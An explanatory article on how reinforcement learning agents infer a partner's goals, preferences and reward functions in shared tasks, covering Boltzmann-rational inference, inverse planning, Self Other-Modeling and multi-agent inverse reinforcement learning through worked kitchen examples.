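# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn Each Other's Goals, Preferences and Reward Functions in Shared Tasks

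## Shared tasks in which one agent cannot see what another wants

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. When several agents share a task, the best action for one often depends on what another is trying to achieve, and often nobody has told it what that is. It has to infer its partner's goal from the partner's actions or from the praise and correction the partner gives it. The partner may be another program or a person.

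Suppose two cooks, Ana and Ben, share a small kitchen. Ana has decided to make either soup or salad, but Ben does not know which, and they cannot talk. If she is making soup, he should fetch a bowl and keep clear of the pot. If she is making salad, he should start on the lettuce. Researchers study simulated kitchens like this one, modelled on the video game Overcooked. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built several in which programs chop tomato and lettuce and plate them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) describes a simpler version where the only dish is onion soup.

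### The kitchen as a formal problem

The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, including where Ana and Ben stand, what each is carrying and how many onions are in the pot. An *action* is one move, such as stepping left or putting down a plate. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ana's might give a 90% probability of moving toward the pot when she is holding an onion. The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action. In the onion-soup kitchen, the players each receive 20 points only after they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it.

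No step before the serving earns a reward, so a cook who looked only at immediate reward would have no reason to pick up an onion. The cook is guided instead by *value*, the sum of rewards to expect from here on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so 20 points that are ten steps away after a step in the right direction are worth about 7.0 now. If a step in the wrong direction leaves them twelve steps away, they are worth about 5.6. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is written Q(s, a). A cook who took each of these steps half the time would average about 6.3, so the right step has an *advantage* of roughly 0.7 over that policy. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent rational when it acts to maximise its expected sum of rewards.

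Two cooks working in one kitchen are an example of a *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of the agents, the states, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted. The current state must contain everything from the past that helps predict the next one, so the agents don't need to remember earlier events. Ben's reward may depend on Ana's actions as well as his own. If Ana keeps to one policy, Ben's *best response* is the policy that earns him the most reward given hers.

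Ben can see the whole kitchen, but he cannot directly see which recipe Ana has chosen. If he assumes that she follows one fixed policy when she makes soup and another when she makes salad, he can treat her as part of the environment and the recipe as a hidden part of the state. His problem is then a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. If the kitchen has 1,000 configurations and there are two recipes, the problem has 2,000 states. Ben acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over what he cannot see. He can describe this belief with one number, the probability that Ana is making soup.

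Treating a partner as part of the environment simplifies the problem but leaves out any reason she might have to make herself understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human as a second decision-maker largely because of this omission.

### Actions, goals, preferences and reward functions

At a minimum, Ben can learn to predict Ana's next action. If he expects her to step into the narrow gap between the counters, he can stay out of it. Such predictions are easy to score because the partner's actual action is known one step later, and researchers sometimes take them as a sign that an agent has formed any model of its partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the agent's predicted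 next state.

An agent can correctly predict its partner's next step without knowing the partner's goal. If Ben knows Ana's goal, he can fetch the bowl while the onions are still raw. According to Wang and colleagues, cooks must split up the jobs, work together on a job that needs two, and keep out of each other's way. Predicting the next step helps mostly with the last of these. The first two require some idea of what the partner is working on. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) say that knowing a partner's goal and plan is extremely useful for long-term planning.

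An experiment by Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes predicting a partner's actions from inferring its goal. Two agents have ten moves each on a grid that holds twelve coins, four in each of three colours. The game secretly assigns each agent a colour. Their shared final score is the square of the number of coins the pair collected in one agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the other agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the unwanted third colour. Three coins in each agent's colour and two in the third, for example, give 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. Two of the networks tested learned to predict the partner's next move, and they were right about half the time with five moves to choose from. Yet on average they collected as many unwanted coins as coins in the partner's colour. An agent that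 explicitly guessed the partner's colour and kept updating that guess collected clearly more of the partner's coins than of the unwanted ones. The comparison is not quite even, because the designers had given that agent a slot for each colour the partner might have, while the action predictors had to discover that the partner's colour was what mattered.

Ben may know Ana's goal but still need to learn her *preferences*, meaning how she ranks outcomes or how much weight she puts on their features. He needs these to work out how she would like to reach the goal and what she would settle for instead. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an Overcooked example in which both players are making soup, but the human dislikes onions and takes only tomatoes. The trained agent ignores this and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

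Ana's ranking of the dishes isn't enough for Ben to decide whether to take a gamble. Suppose she prefers tomato soup to salad and salad to onion soup. One unopened box is left, with an even chance of holding tomatoes or onions. If Ben opens it and finds onions, the cooks have to make onion soup. If the three dishes are worth 20, 15 and 4 to Ana, opening the box is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 on average, so Ben should make the salad. If the salad is worth only 8, he should open the box, even though her ranking is the same. He needs the numerical values in her reward function to decide what to risk and how long to wait.

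Knowing another agent's reward function also helps predict what it will do in new situations, which matters more in practice. Suppose someone moves the pot to the opposite wall. If Ben has only counted how often Ana turned left at the counter, he will predict that she turns left again. If he knows that she wants soup, he can work out how she would get it in the new kitchen. Albrecht and Stone note that methods that reconstruct a policy from observed action frequencies may have no way to extend past observations to unseen situations. As a remedy, they describe assuming that the other agent maximises some utility function, estimating that function, and predicting the agent's actions by maximising it from the agent's position.

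*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a robot gains from modelling a person's reward function instead of predicting their movements directly. In a driving simulation, a robot car in the middle lane has two trucks ahead, blocking the centre and right lanes. It does best by merging left in front of a simulated human driver, who will make room if the robot starts to move over. One version of the robot assumed that the human was maximising a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars and forward progress, and learned the weights. Another used a neural network to predict the human's movements. The reward-based version did better even when both had trained only on a human driving alone, before seeing any interaction. Trained on the same demonstrations, the direct predictor never learned to merge in front. It caught up only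 when it was trained on data from the best possible policy, and then it needed roughly ten times as much. The reward-based model also tended to transfer better when the human's behaviour was changed after training.

These results favour reward models when data are scarce, but much of their advantage came from the experimental setup. In the main test, the simulated human fitted the reward model's assumptions exactly, and the model included a term for avoiding collisions from the start. When the assumptions were wrong, some of the wrong predictions happened to help. For example, the robot expected an aggressive driver to slow down more than the driver did, so it attempted a merge that succeeded. Swamy and colleagues expect that direct prediction would usually do better than reward models with enough of the right data.

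### Whose reward the learner earns

Ben's reasons for wanting to know Ana's recipe may differ depending on what he is rewarded for. Huh and Mohapatra classify multi-agent problems as cooperative, adversarial or mixed, according to whether the agents' goals agree. When part of the objective is hidden, it also matters which agents know which parts.

The agents in the coin game share one common reward, and each knows the part of it that depends on its own colour. Raileanu and colleagues built another such task, in which both agents receive 3 points when either reaches its own goal, but each goal lies behind a door that stays open only while someone stands on the matching switch. The agent that takes the switch has to set aside its own goal and work out the other's. Each agent makes inferences about the other, at least until they have settled who does what.

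A helper may instead earn *its partner's reward*, starting with only a prior over what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees a person wanting coffee in the morning. The robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself, so it is scored by the person's reward function while still learning what that function is. In their formal version, the assistance game, both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

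In other tasks, an agent earns its own reward and knows what it is, but its best action depends on the partner's goal. Suppose Ben wants soup for himself and the pot takes two people to lift. Going to the pot makes sense only if Ana wants soup too. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) study this case in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. In one of their tasks, each corner of a grid gives a reward only if both agents go there, and a given corner may be worth 1 to one agent and 0 to the other. An agent that goes to the centre alone gets 0.2. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent gains from it and either the partner also gains or the agent can reach it alone. An agent that misjudges its partner can end up waiting in a corner for a partner that never comes. The partner can also be a rival, as in a third game from Raileanu and colleagues, where two agents need overlapping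 ingredients and there is enough for only one of them to finish.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues also measured how much a model of the partner helps. In a fruit-collecting task, each agent displayed a noisy cue about which fruits it wanted. Adding a component that learned to predict the partner's actions raised the average return by 5.5% when the cue was fairly clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no cue. So the component seems to have supplied the missing goal information, even though it was trained only on actions. This qualifies the lesson of the coin game, because a network that learns to predict actions may also learn something about goals. Whether it does depends on how much the partner's actions reveal about its goal and on how the agent uses what the predictor has learned.

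### From a step toward the pot to a belief about soup

To get from actions to goals, Ben needs some assumption about how Ana's actions depend on her goal. If he took her to be perfect, a single clumsy step away from the pot would rule out soup for good. The usual assumption is milder: she is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better actions are likelier but not certain. For a goal *g*,

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′)),

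where Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action if *g* is the goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the best action every time. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to Luce in 1959, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making.

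Put Ana midway between the pot and the chopping board, and let Ben's prior belief in soup be 0.5. If she is making soup, a step toward the pot has value 1 and a step toward the board has value 0. If she is making salad, the values are the other way round. Take β = 2. She steps toward the pot. Under soup the probability of that step is e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88; under salad it is 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the step:

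P(soup | step) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88.

If she takes a second step with the same values, the belief of 0.88 becomes the new prior, and the same calculation gives about 0.98. Each step toward the pot multiplies the odds on soup by e², about 7.4, so two steps raise the odds from 1 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A step back toward the board would cancel the effect of one step toward the pot.

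With β = 0, the step has probability 0.5 under either recipe, and Ben learns nothing however long he watches. With β = 0.5, the first step raises his belief only to 0.62. A high β doesn't help if Ana fetches a plate that both recipes need equally, because both hypotheses then predict the step equally well. And since the formula contains only the product of β and the values, Ben cannot tell from Ana's choices alone whether she is a careful cook with little at stake or a careless one with a lot at stake.

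*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two justifications for the formula besides convenience: it is the least committal distribution that matches certain facts about observed behaviour, and it follows from a model of agents who must spend energy to find out which choice is best. But the formula treats every mistake as random. Ana's chance of making one depends only on how much the actions differ in value. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* points out that it does not depend on how hard those values are to work out. Real cooks also have habits and biases that push them the same way every time.

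In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness and optimism, and computed the exact posterior over their possible rewards. An observer that mistook a systematic bias for random noise could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, so noise is not a safe default assumption when a partner's errors have a pattern. With the right model of the bias, though, the observer often learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person, who may act the same way under several different rewards.

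Ben's update is a small case of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour that is roughly optimal for it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward function. In the Bayesian version, the observer considers a set of candidate reward functions, as Ben considers two recipes. The observer multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability it gives to every action seen so far, then rescales the results to sum to one. The answer is seldom unique, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Classic IRL also assumes that the demonstrator does the task as efficiently as she would with nobody watching. If Ana knows that Ben is trying to guess the recipe, she may well take a longer route to the pot that makes her choice more obvious.

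## Inferring a partner's goal from its actions

Knowing Ana's goal helps Ben only until the soup is served, so he has to guess it from a few of her steps. One way to do this is *inverse planning*. Ben lists the goals Ana might have, works out how she would best pursue each one from where she is standing, and compares those plans with what she does. He then uses the Boltzmann-rational update to shift his belief toward the goals whose plans fit. The planning supplies the value of each action under each goal, which the update requires.

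Ben needs to plan because the best route to a goal doesn't always head toward it. Suppose the pot is just to Ana's right but behind a long counter, and the shortest way to it is six steps, round the counter's left-hand end. The chopping board is three steps to her right. Ana steps left, which takes her further from both in a straight line. However, she is now five steps from the pot by the shortest route, and a step right would have left her seven steps away. If each step has a reward of −1 and she wants the pot, the step left has a value of −6 and the step right −8. If she wants the board, the values are −5 and −3. With β = 1.3 and only these two moves available, she would step left with probability 0.93 if she were making soup and 0.07 if she were making salad. Ben's belief that she is making soup therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.93.

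The drawback is that Ben has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate goal, and solve it again as the kitchen changes. This is easy with two recipes but hard with thousands. The home helper in *NOPA* (2023) works from a set of proposed goals and drops those that don't fit the main agent's actions. In one example, the main agent picks up a fork at step 8, and the helper becomes confident that it is setting the table for at least one person. The helper can also return objects it has fetched once it infers that nobody needs them, so a wrong early guess may lead only to a wasted trip.

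### Working out who is doing which job

In Wang and colleagues' simulated kitchens, both cooks are given the recipe, but neither is told which job the other has taken on. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, uses inverse planning to infer this. Each cook assigns a probability to each possible *allocation*, a complete list of who is doing what. With two cooks and two jobs, there are four allocations: Ana chops the tomato and Ben the lettuce, the reverse, both work on the tomato, or both work on the lettuce.

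For a given allocation of jobs, the probability of the cooks' latest moves is the product of the probabilities of their individual moves. Suppose Ana steps toward the tomato and Ben toward the lettuce, and each of these moves has probability 0.93 for a cook doing that job and 0.07 for a cook doing the other. If all four allocations were equally likely beforehand, the one with Ana on the tomato and Ben on the lettuce now has a probability of about 0.87. The two in which they share a job have about 0.06 each, and the reverse allocation has less than 0.01.

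The prior over allocations excludes any job that can't begin yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole, and favours allocations with jobs the cooks can finish quickly. Each cook then picks the most probable allocation and does its own part. If the cooks have different jobs, each predicts how the other will move and plans around that. If they share a job, each imagines a single planner controlling both of them and carries out its own half of the plan. This is how two cooks separated by a counter come to pass a tomato across it without being programmed to.

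Each cook ignores its own private intentions and reasons only from the history that both can see, as a bystander would, so the two cooks tend to arrive at similar beliefs. This also avoids a regress. According to *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a complete model of a team whose members may not know the goal would have to include each member's beliefs about the goal and how each member infers them.

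Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each and a limit of 100 time steps. Two cooks using it finished in 35.3 steps on average. Two greedy cooks, which each took whatever job they could finish soonest, needed 71.1. Cooks that started from the same prior over allocations of jobs but never updated it needed 37.6, so watching each other saved only about two steps. Cooks that did update, but started with all allocations equally likely, needed 50.4. With two cooks, a sensible prior contributed more than the inference did.

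The inference mattered more with three cooks, who took 34.5 steps with updating and 41.3 without. It also mattered when a recipe's steps could be done in several orders and neither cook could reach everything. Without updating, one cook might hold a plate while the other held the lettuce, and neither would put anything down. Bayesian Delegation also helped with unfamiliar partners, finishing in 58.9 steps when paired with a greedy cook.

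Bayesian Delegation's inferences also resembled people's. Wang and colleagues showed 45 participants six scenes of two cooks at work and asked how likely it was that each cook was doing various jobs. Of the five methods, Bayesian Delegation matched the average answers best, though the researchers had chosen β = 1.3 to fit data from this same experiment. They also report that a cook using this method can't tell when its own part of a shared job is over. After passing the lettuce across the counter, it still treats the chopping as its job when it should move on to something else.

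### Using one's own policy as a model of the partner

In 2018, Raileanu and colleagues introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method for inferring a partner's goal without planning for each possible goal. The idea is that an agent that has learned to pursue every possible goal already has a model of how another agent would pursue them. It can therefore infer its partner's goal by working out which goal would have led it to do what its partner just did.

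1. Ben's neural network takes in the state of the game, his own goal and his current guess at Ana's goal. It gives a probability for each of his possible moves, and he makes one.
2. Ana moves, and Ben sees the move.
3. Ben runs the same network again from Ana's position with the two goals swapped. His guess at her goal goes where the actor's own goal belongs, and his own goal goes where the guess belongs. The output is what he would do in her place.
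4. He compares this output with her actual move and adjusts the guess by gradient descent, which means changing it a little at a time in the direction that makes her move more probable. The network itself stays fixed. He usually makes ten such adjustments per turn.

Ben's guess about Ana's goal has one number for each possible goal, and the numbers start equal. If Ben's network outputs a step toward the pot 90% of the time when the goal is soup and 10% of the time when it is salad, a step toward the pot by Ana raises the number for soup. Ben acts only on the goal with the highest number, so he can't hedge between two likely goals as a cook using a full belief could. The reward changes the network's weights only after the game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

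In the step 3 swap, Ben puts his true goal where Ana's guess about it should go. He therefore models her as already knowing what he wants, although early in the game she doesn't.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method on three games. In symbols, the shared score in the coin game is

R = (a_A + b_A)² + (a_B + b_B)² − (a_C + b_C)²,

where *a* and *b* count the coins that Ana and Ben pick up, and the subscripts stand for Ana's colour, Ben's colour and the colour that neither wants. Because of the squares, one more coin in a colour of which the pair already has *n* changes the reward by 2n + 1. If they have two coins in each colour, the next one in Ana's colour adds 5 and the next unwanted one costs 5. If Ben can't tell which of the two colours is Ana's, picking up either is a gamble worth zero on average, and he does best to concentrate on his own.

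This helps explain why the two networks that predicted the partner's moves couldn't distinguish useful coins from harmful ones. Much of a player's movement is probably the same whatever its goal colour. For example, it won't walk into a wall, and it seldom turns straight back. A network can predict these moves correctly without identifying the colour, yet miss the few that reveal it, such as a turn away from a nearby red coin toward a distant blue one. Even if the network learned something about the colour, the agent would still have to learn how to use that information from a single reward at the end of each game. With Self Other-Modeling, the estimate of the colour is a direct input to the policy.

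Agents using Self Other-Modeling began to favour their partner's coins over the unwanted ones after about 2 million training epochs, around the time their guesses levelled off at 75% correct. They still collected fewer coins in the partner's colour than in their own. Agents that were told the partner's colour collected equal numbers of both.

In the recipe game, agents compete for scarce ingredients. One might need two suns and a star, and the other two stars and a moon, on a grid with only two of each item. If the first agent takes a star, the second can't finish, so an agent that knows its rival's recipe knows what to grab first. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against each of the three comparison methods, which won about 15–20%. It lost by a large margin to an agent that was told its rival's recipe.

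The gain was smaller in the door game, where one agent holds a door open for the other. In this game, an agent's own policy is a good model of its partner only after the agent has learned both roles. The agent also took more steps to identify its partner's goal, which left less time to act on it.

Across the three games, the agent identified its partner's goal in about 60–80% of episodes, counting only guesses that stayed correct until the end. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of those successes came within the first five steps. In the coin game, the agent had therefore identified its partner's colour by the fifth of 20 steps in roughly 60% of all episodes. These 2018 results showed that a learning agent could infer goals as it played and earn more reward by doing so. But the grids had at most 64 squares, no game had more than five possible goals, and the partners could do everything the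 agent could.

### When the partner has different abilities

A changed version of the kitchen with the long counter shows what happens when that last condition fails. The chopping board is now on the left, and a new gap in the counter on the right leads straight to the pot. Ben can squeeze through the gap, but Ana is pushing a trolley and can't, so she has to go left whether she is making soup or salad.

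Ana steps left. Ben asks what he would be making if he had made that move. For soup he would have gone right, through the gap, so he concludes that she is making salad. With the same numbers as before, his belief in salad rises to 0.93 after one step and above 0.99 after two. It should have stayed at 0.5, because her steps carry no information about the recipe. Watching her for longer makes him more confident but no more accurate. The same error can occur in inverse planning if the planner gives Ana Ben's abilities, but it is easier to fix there because the designer can change what the simulated Ana can do, whereas in Self Other-Modeling the abilities are built into the learned policy. Raileanu and colleagues list partners with different actions and roles as future work.

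Ben could try to infer Ana's abilities as well as her goal, but each possible combination is then a separate hypothesis. With five goals and four abilities that she may or may not have, there are 5 × 2⁴ = 80 hypotheses, and many predict the same actions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) simplifies the problem by assuming that both agents know the goal, so that only the partner's abilities are hidden. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) uses demonstrations to estimate what a constrained robot can do. One of its comparison methods is a planner that ignores the demonstrations and assumes a fixed set of capabilities, much as Ben did. Knowing either a partner's goal or its abilities makes the other easier to infer, but an agent may know neither when it meets a new partner.

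### Unknown teammates whose rewards may change

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative AI Teaming in Unknown Environments via Active Goal Deduction*, dropped the idea that the agent's own policy should stand in for its partner's. Their agents join a team of strangers without knowing what reward the strangers are pursuing. The agents prepare by learning from a large cast of stand-ins. The designers sample many reward functions, train a stand-in on each, and record what it does in each situation. When the real teammate acts, the method scores a candidate reward R by how closely the teammate's behaviour resembles that of stand-ins with similar rewards:

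p(o, a | R) ∝ Σ_j K((o, a), (o_j, a_j)) · K_R(R, R_j) / Σ_l K_R(R, R_l).

Here *o* is what the teammate observed, *a* is what it did, and *j* and *l* run over the recorded examples. K and K_R measure similarity and fall toward zero as two behaviours or two rewards grow further apart. Multiplying the scores for all observed steps by the prior gives a belief over rewards. This stage requires no planning because that was done while training the stand-ins. The helpers' policies take the reward function as an input, so a new estimate changes their behaviour at once without further training.

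In a revised version, published in 2025 as *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, the researchers argue that a helper shouldn't simply act on the most probable reward. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to its teammate putting no weight on attacking and a 40% probability to a weight of 1. The most probable weight is 0, but the average is 0.4. If reward is proportional to the weight, an action's expected reward is its reward at the average weight, so a helper that acted on 0 would undervalue every attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning with an unbiased estimate leads to an optimal policy. But their proof that their own estimates are unbiased assumes unlimited examples and observations, so it has little bearing on the first few moments with an unfamiliar teammate.

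One of their tests was a chase in which the unknown teammates changed their behaviour every 20 epochs, and the helpers needed 5–10 of those epochs to adapt. Another used battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which the teammates' hidden reward combined keeping their own side healthy with damaging the enemy. On one map, the helpers that inferred this reward earned an average of 2.31 across 11 kinds of teammate. The best helper with a fixed style earned 2.07, and the best helper trained to cope with many rewards without inferring any earned 1.80. The new method averaged 98.9% of the top score with each teammate in the results table, although the paper's text reports 99.2% and counts only eight teammates. With an aggressive teammate, the inferring helper scored 3.73, less than the 3.88 scored by a helper that was always aggressive.

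The method still makes the strong assumptions that teammates competently maximise their hidden reward and that this reward resembles those sampled in training. In the StarCraft battles, it placed each teammate on a scale from cautious to aggressive. A partner with Ana's trolley would cause trouble here too, unless some of the stand-ins used in training had trolleys.

### Doing without a list of goals

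The designers of all these methods must specify the possible goals in advance, whether as five doors, a set of recipes or a weighting of known rewards. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) object in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a list is often unavailable. They also doubt that any one kind of prediction can replace it, since a rock-paper-scissors player only needs to predict the opponent's next move, while a chess player also needs to foresee positions many moves ahead.

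A system called MIX predicts four things: the other agents' next actions, what those agents can currently see, the future state of the game, and the learning agent's own future reward. A separate network produces a summary for each prediction. Another part of the system learns from the agent's rewards how much weight to give each summary, so the weights depend on what proves useful in a particular game. During training the system needs the other agents' observations and actions, but afterwards it works from the agent's own observations and past actions.

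Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with three earlier methods and with an agent that had no model of the others. They used a three-card form of poker, a chase in which the prey sees only what is nearby, a food-gathering game, and a football scenario with six opponents. MIX generally matched or beat the alternatives. In poker, it tied for best with a method that predicts the opponent's next action and current view. In food gathering, a method that predicts future states matched MIX against some groups of opponents and slightly beat it against one unfamiliar group. That future-state method did worse than the agent with no model in one version of the chase.

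Each of the four summaries did poorly in at least one game when an agent used it alone. The one built on predicted actions was generally weak but did very well in football. In some games, unlike the coin game, the next action may be most of what an agent needs to know.

With this more flexible approach, the agent no longer has an explicit guess at a goal. A simple classifier could often identify the agent's opponent from MIX's summary, so the summary contains information about the other agents. But people can't read a goal such as "soup" from it, and a planner can't use it to replan when someone moves the pot. The tests also mostly involved opponents. Food gathering came closest to a shared task, since two agents competed for food but had to work together to collect the larger items.

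### Partners who believe something different

Even if Ben knows that Ana wants a salad, he can misread her if he overlooks what she doesn't know, such as when she walks to the fridge for lettuce that he has already taken out. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from what it thinks its partner believes. Active inference is a theory of decision-making in which an agent favours actions that should lead to observations it prefers or teach it something. To plan, the agent first works out what its partner would do given the partner's beliefs and goals. It then chooses its own best action for each possibility, weighs the possibilities by how likely they are, and repeats the process for later steps.

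In one test, two agents started in opposite corners of a 3×3 grid and had to swap places. The shortest route for both ran through the centre, but agents that entered the same square became stuck for good. Without a model of each other, both agents moved to the centre and got stuck. When one agent had a model of the other, it predicted that the other would take the centre and went around that square. In the second test, both agents knew of one apple and were equally far from it. Without the model, they both went for it, and only one could eat. With the model, one agent left the known apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another.

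Pitliya and colleagues gave their agent the partner's goal from the start, so their tests show what an agent can do with a known goal rather than how to infer one. The tests are also single illustrations, without averages over repeated runs, and the comparison agents had no useful prediction of where the other agent would move. A related system in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) learns to predict the other agent from their past interactions. Learning during play helped cooperation only modestly, and mainly when the agents were already close to cooperating. It could not replace a separate setting that fixes how much weight an agent gives to the other's welfare.

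## Recovering reward functions from the behaviour of several agents

Without a list of possible goals, an observer has to consider every reward function that could explain the behaviour it sees, and there are always many. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Doubling every reward in a function that fits produces another that fits, because the best policy stays the same.

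Rewards can also cancel out over time. Suppose Ana earns 20 for serving soup and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We then add a bonus of 4.5 for picking up an onion, a charge of 0.5 for each further step she holds it, and a charge of 5 for putting it down. After discounting, these additions sum to zero however long she holds the onion, so her best policy doesn't change. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. In general, it adds g(s) − γ·E[g(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next state and g can assign any number to each state. In the example, g is −5 while she holds an onion and 0 otherwise.

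An observer could mistake the shaped reward for the true one without doing any harm in the old kitchen. But if someone installed a conveyor belt that took onions out of the cook's hand, a cook trained on the shaped reward would earn about 4 points for every onion it fed to the belt.

Many researchers therefore try to describe the *feasible reward set* rather than pick one reward function. This set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal.

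### What an equilibrium leaves open

With several agents, "optimal" needs a new definition, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual choice is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. The feasible set then contains the reward functions under which the observed policies form an equilibrium.

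Suppose that Ana and Ben each choose between A, going to the soup pot, and B, going to the roasting tray. Either one takes two people to lift. A third cook, Cara, watches them for a month, and they choose (A, A) every time. Here are two rewards that Ana and Ben might share:

| Joint choice | A-only reward | Jackpot reward |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1 | 1 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0 | 0 |
| (B, B) | 0 | 10 |

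Under either reward, a cook who switches to B alone gets 0 instead of 1, so (A, A) is an equilibrium and Cara can't tell the two rewards apart. But the best joint plan depends on which reward is true. If it is the jackpot reward, a new pair of cooks trained on the A-only reward would earn 1 instead of 10. If it is the A-only reward and Cara trains the cooks on the jackpot reward, they go to the roasting tray and earn nothing.

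If one person had controlled both cooks, observing (A, A) would have ruled out the jackpot reward, because under that reward the person would have chosen (B, B). When the cooks choose separately, observing an equilibrium rules out only those rewards under which one agent could do better by switching alone. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observed team already follows the best joint policy for its shared reward. That is a strong assumption, since the team may have settled on the soup pot only because neither cook would gain by switching alone.

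Occasional mistakes would give Cara some evidence. Suppose both cooks are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 and have settled near (A, A), each allowing for the other's slips. Each would choose B about 0.7% of the time under the A-only reward and about 1.6% under the jackpot reward, where the chance that one cook slips makes B more attractive to the other. Cara would need hundreds of observations to notice the difference. Even then, a rate of 1.6% would not identify the reward, because slightly less careful cooks, with β = 4.2, would choose B equally often under the A-only reward.

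Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the feasible set looks like in general when each agent's equilibrium action is certain. As long as all the others take their equilibrium actions, agent *i*'s reward must have the form

R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ·E[V_i(s′)] − (penalty if agent *i* deviates).

V_i can be any function of the state, so the first two terms are just reward shaping. The penalty can be any number from zero up. When some other agent deviates, the equilibrium puts no limit on agent *i*'s reward. (As printed, their lemma extends the formula to those cases too, which would fix the value of (B, B). Their own worked example rightly leaves such values free.)

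That example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. If both always hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. Some of the reward functions that fit this behaviour make stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Others create equilibria that the original game didn't have, in which one hunts stag and the other hare.

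Freihaut and Ramponi propose judging recovered policies by their *Nash imitation gap*, the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The gap is zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium. This measure isn't much use to Cara, because two cooks who choose (A, A) under the jackpot reward have a gap of zero and still miss out on 9 points. Freihaut and Ramponi also give a bound on the number of samples an observer needs, which grows with the number of joint actions. With five moves each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four agents have 625.

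*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further problem, caused by limited data, for two players in a one-shot game. If Ana always chooses A, then A must be at least as good for her as B. But if she chooses B once in a million times, the two must be equally good, because nobody takes a worse action in an exact equilibrium. No realistic amount of data can distinguish these two cases, yet their feasible sets are far apart. The set becomes learnable if each player plays every action they use with at least some minimum probability, or if the players need only be close to equilibrium. Halving the error then takes roughly four times as much data.

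### What randomness reveals

Requiring a reward to fit every equilibrium of the original game can shrink the feasible set. Freihaut and Ramponi consider this, but finding even one equilibrium can be intractable, so they turn to games in which each player gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The players are then Boltzmann-rational toward each other, and their behaviour forms a *quantal response equilibrium*. Each action has a nonzero probability, so how often a player takes it gives information about that player's reward.

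In their stag hunt, two stag hunters get 3 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The hunter with β = 0.5 chooses stag 78% of the time, and the hunter with β = 1 chooses it 89% of the time. An observer who knows both values of β and that the payoffs are symmetric can calculate from these percentages that hunting stag yields about 3 more than hunting hare when the other hunts stag, and about 1 less when the other hunts hare. These differences rule out the strange games above but don't determine the payoffs themselves.

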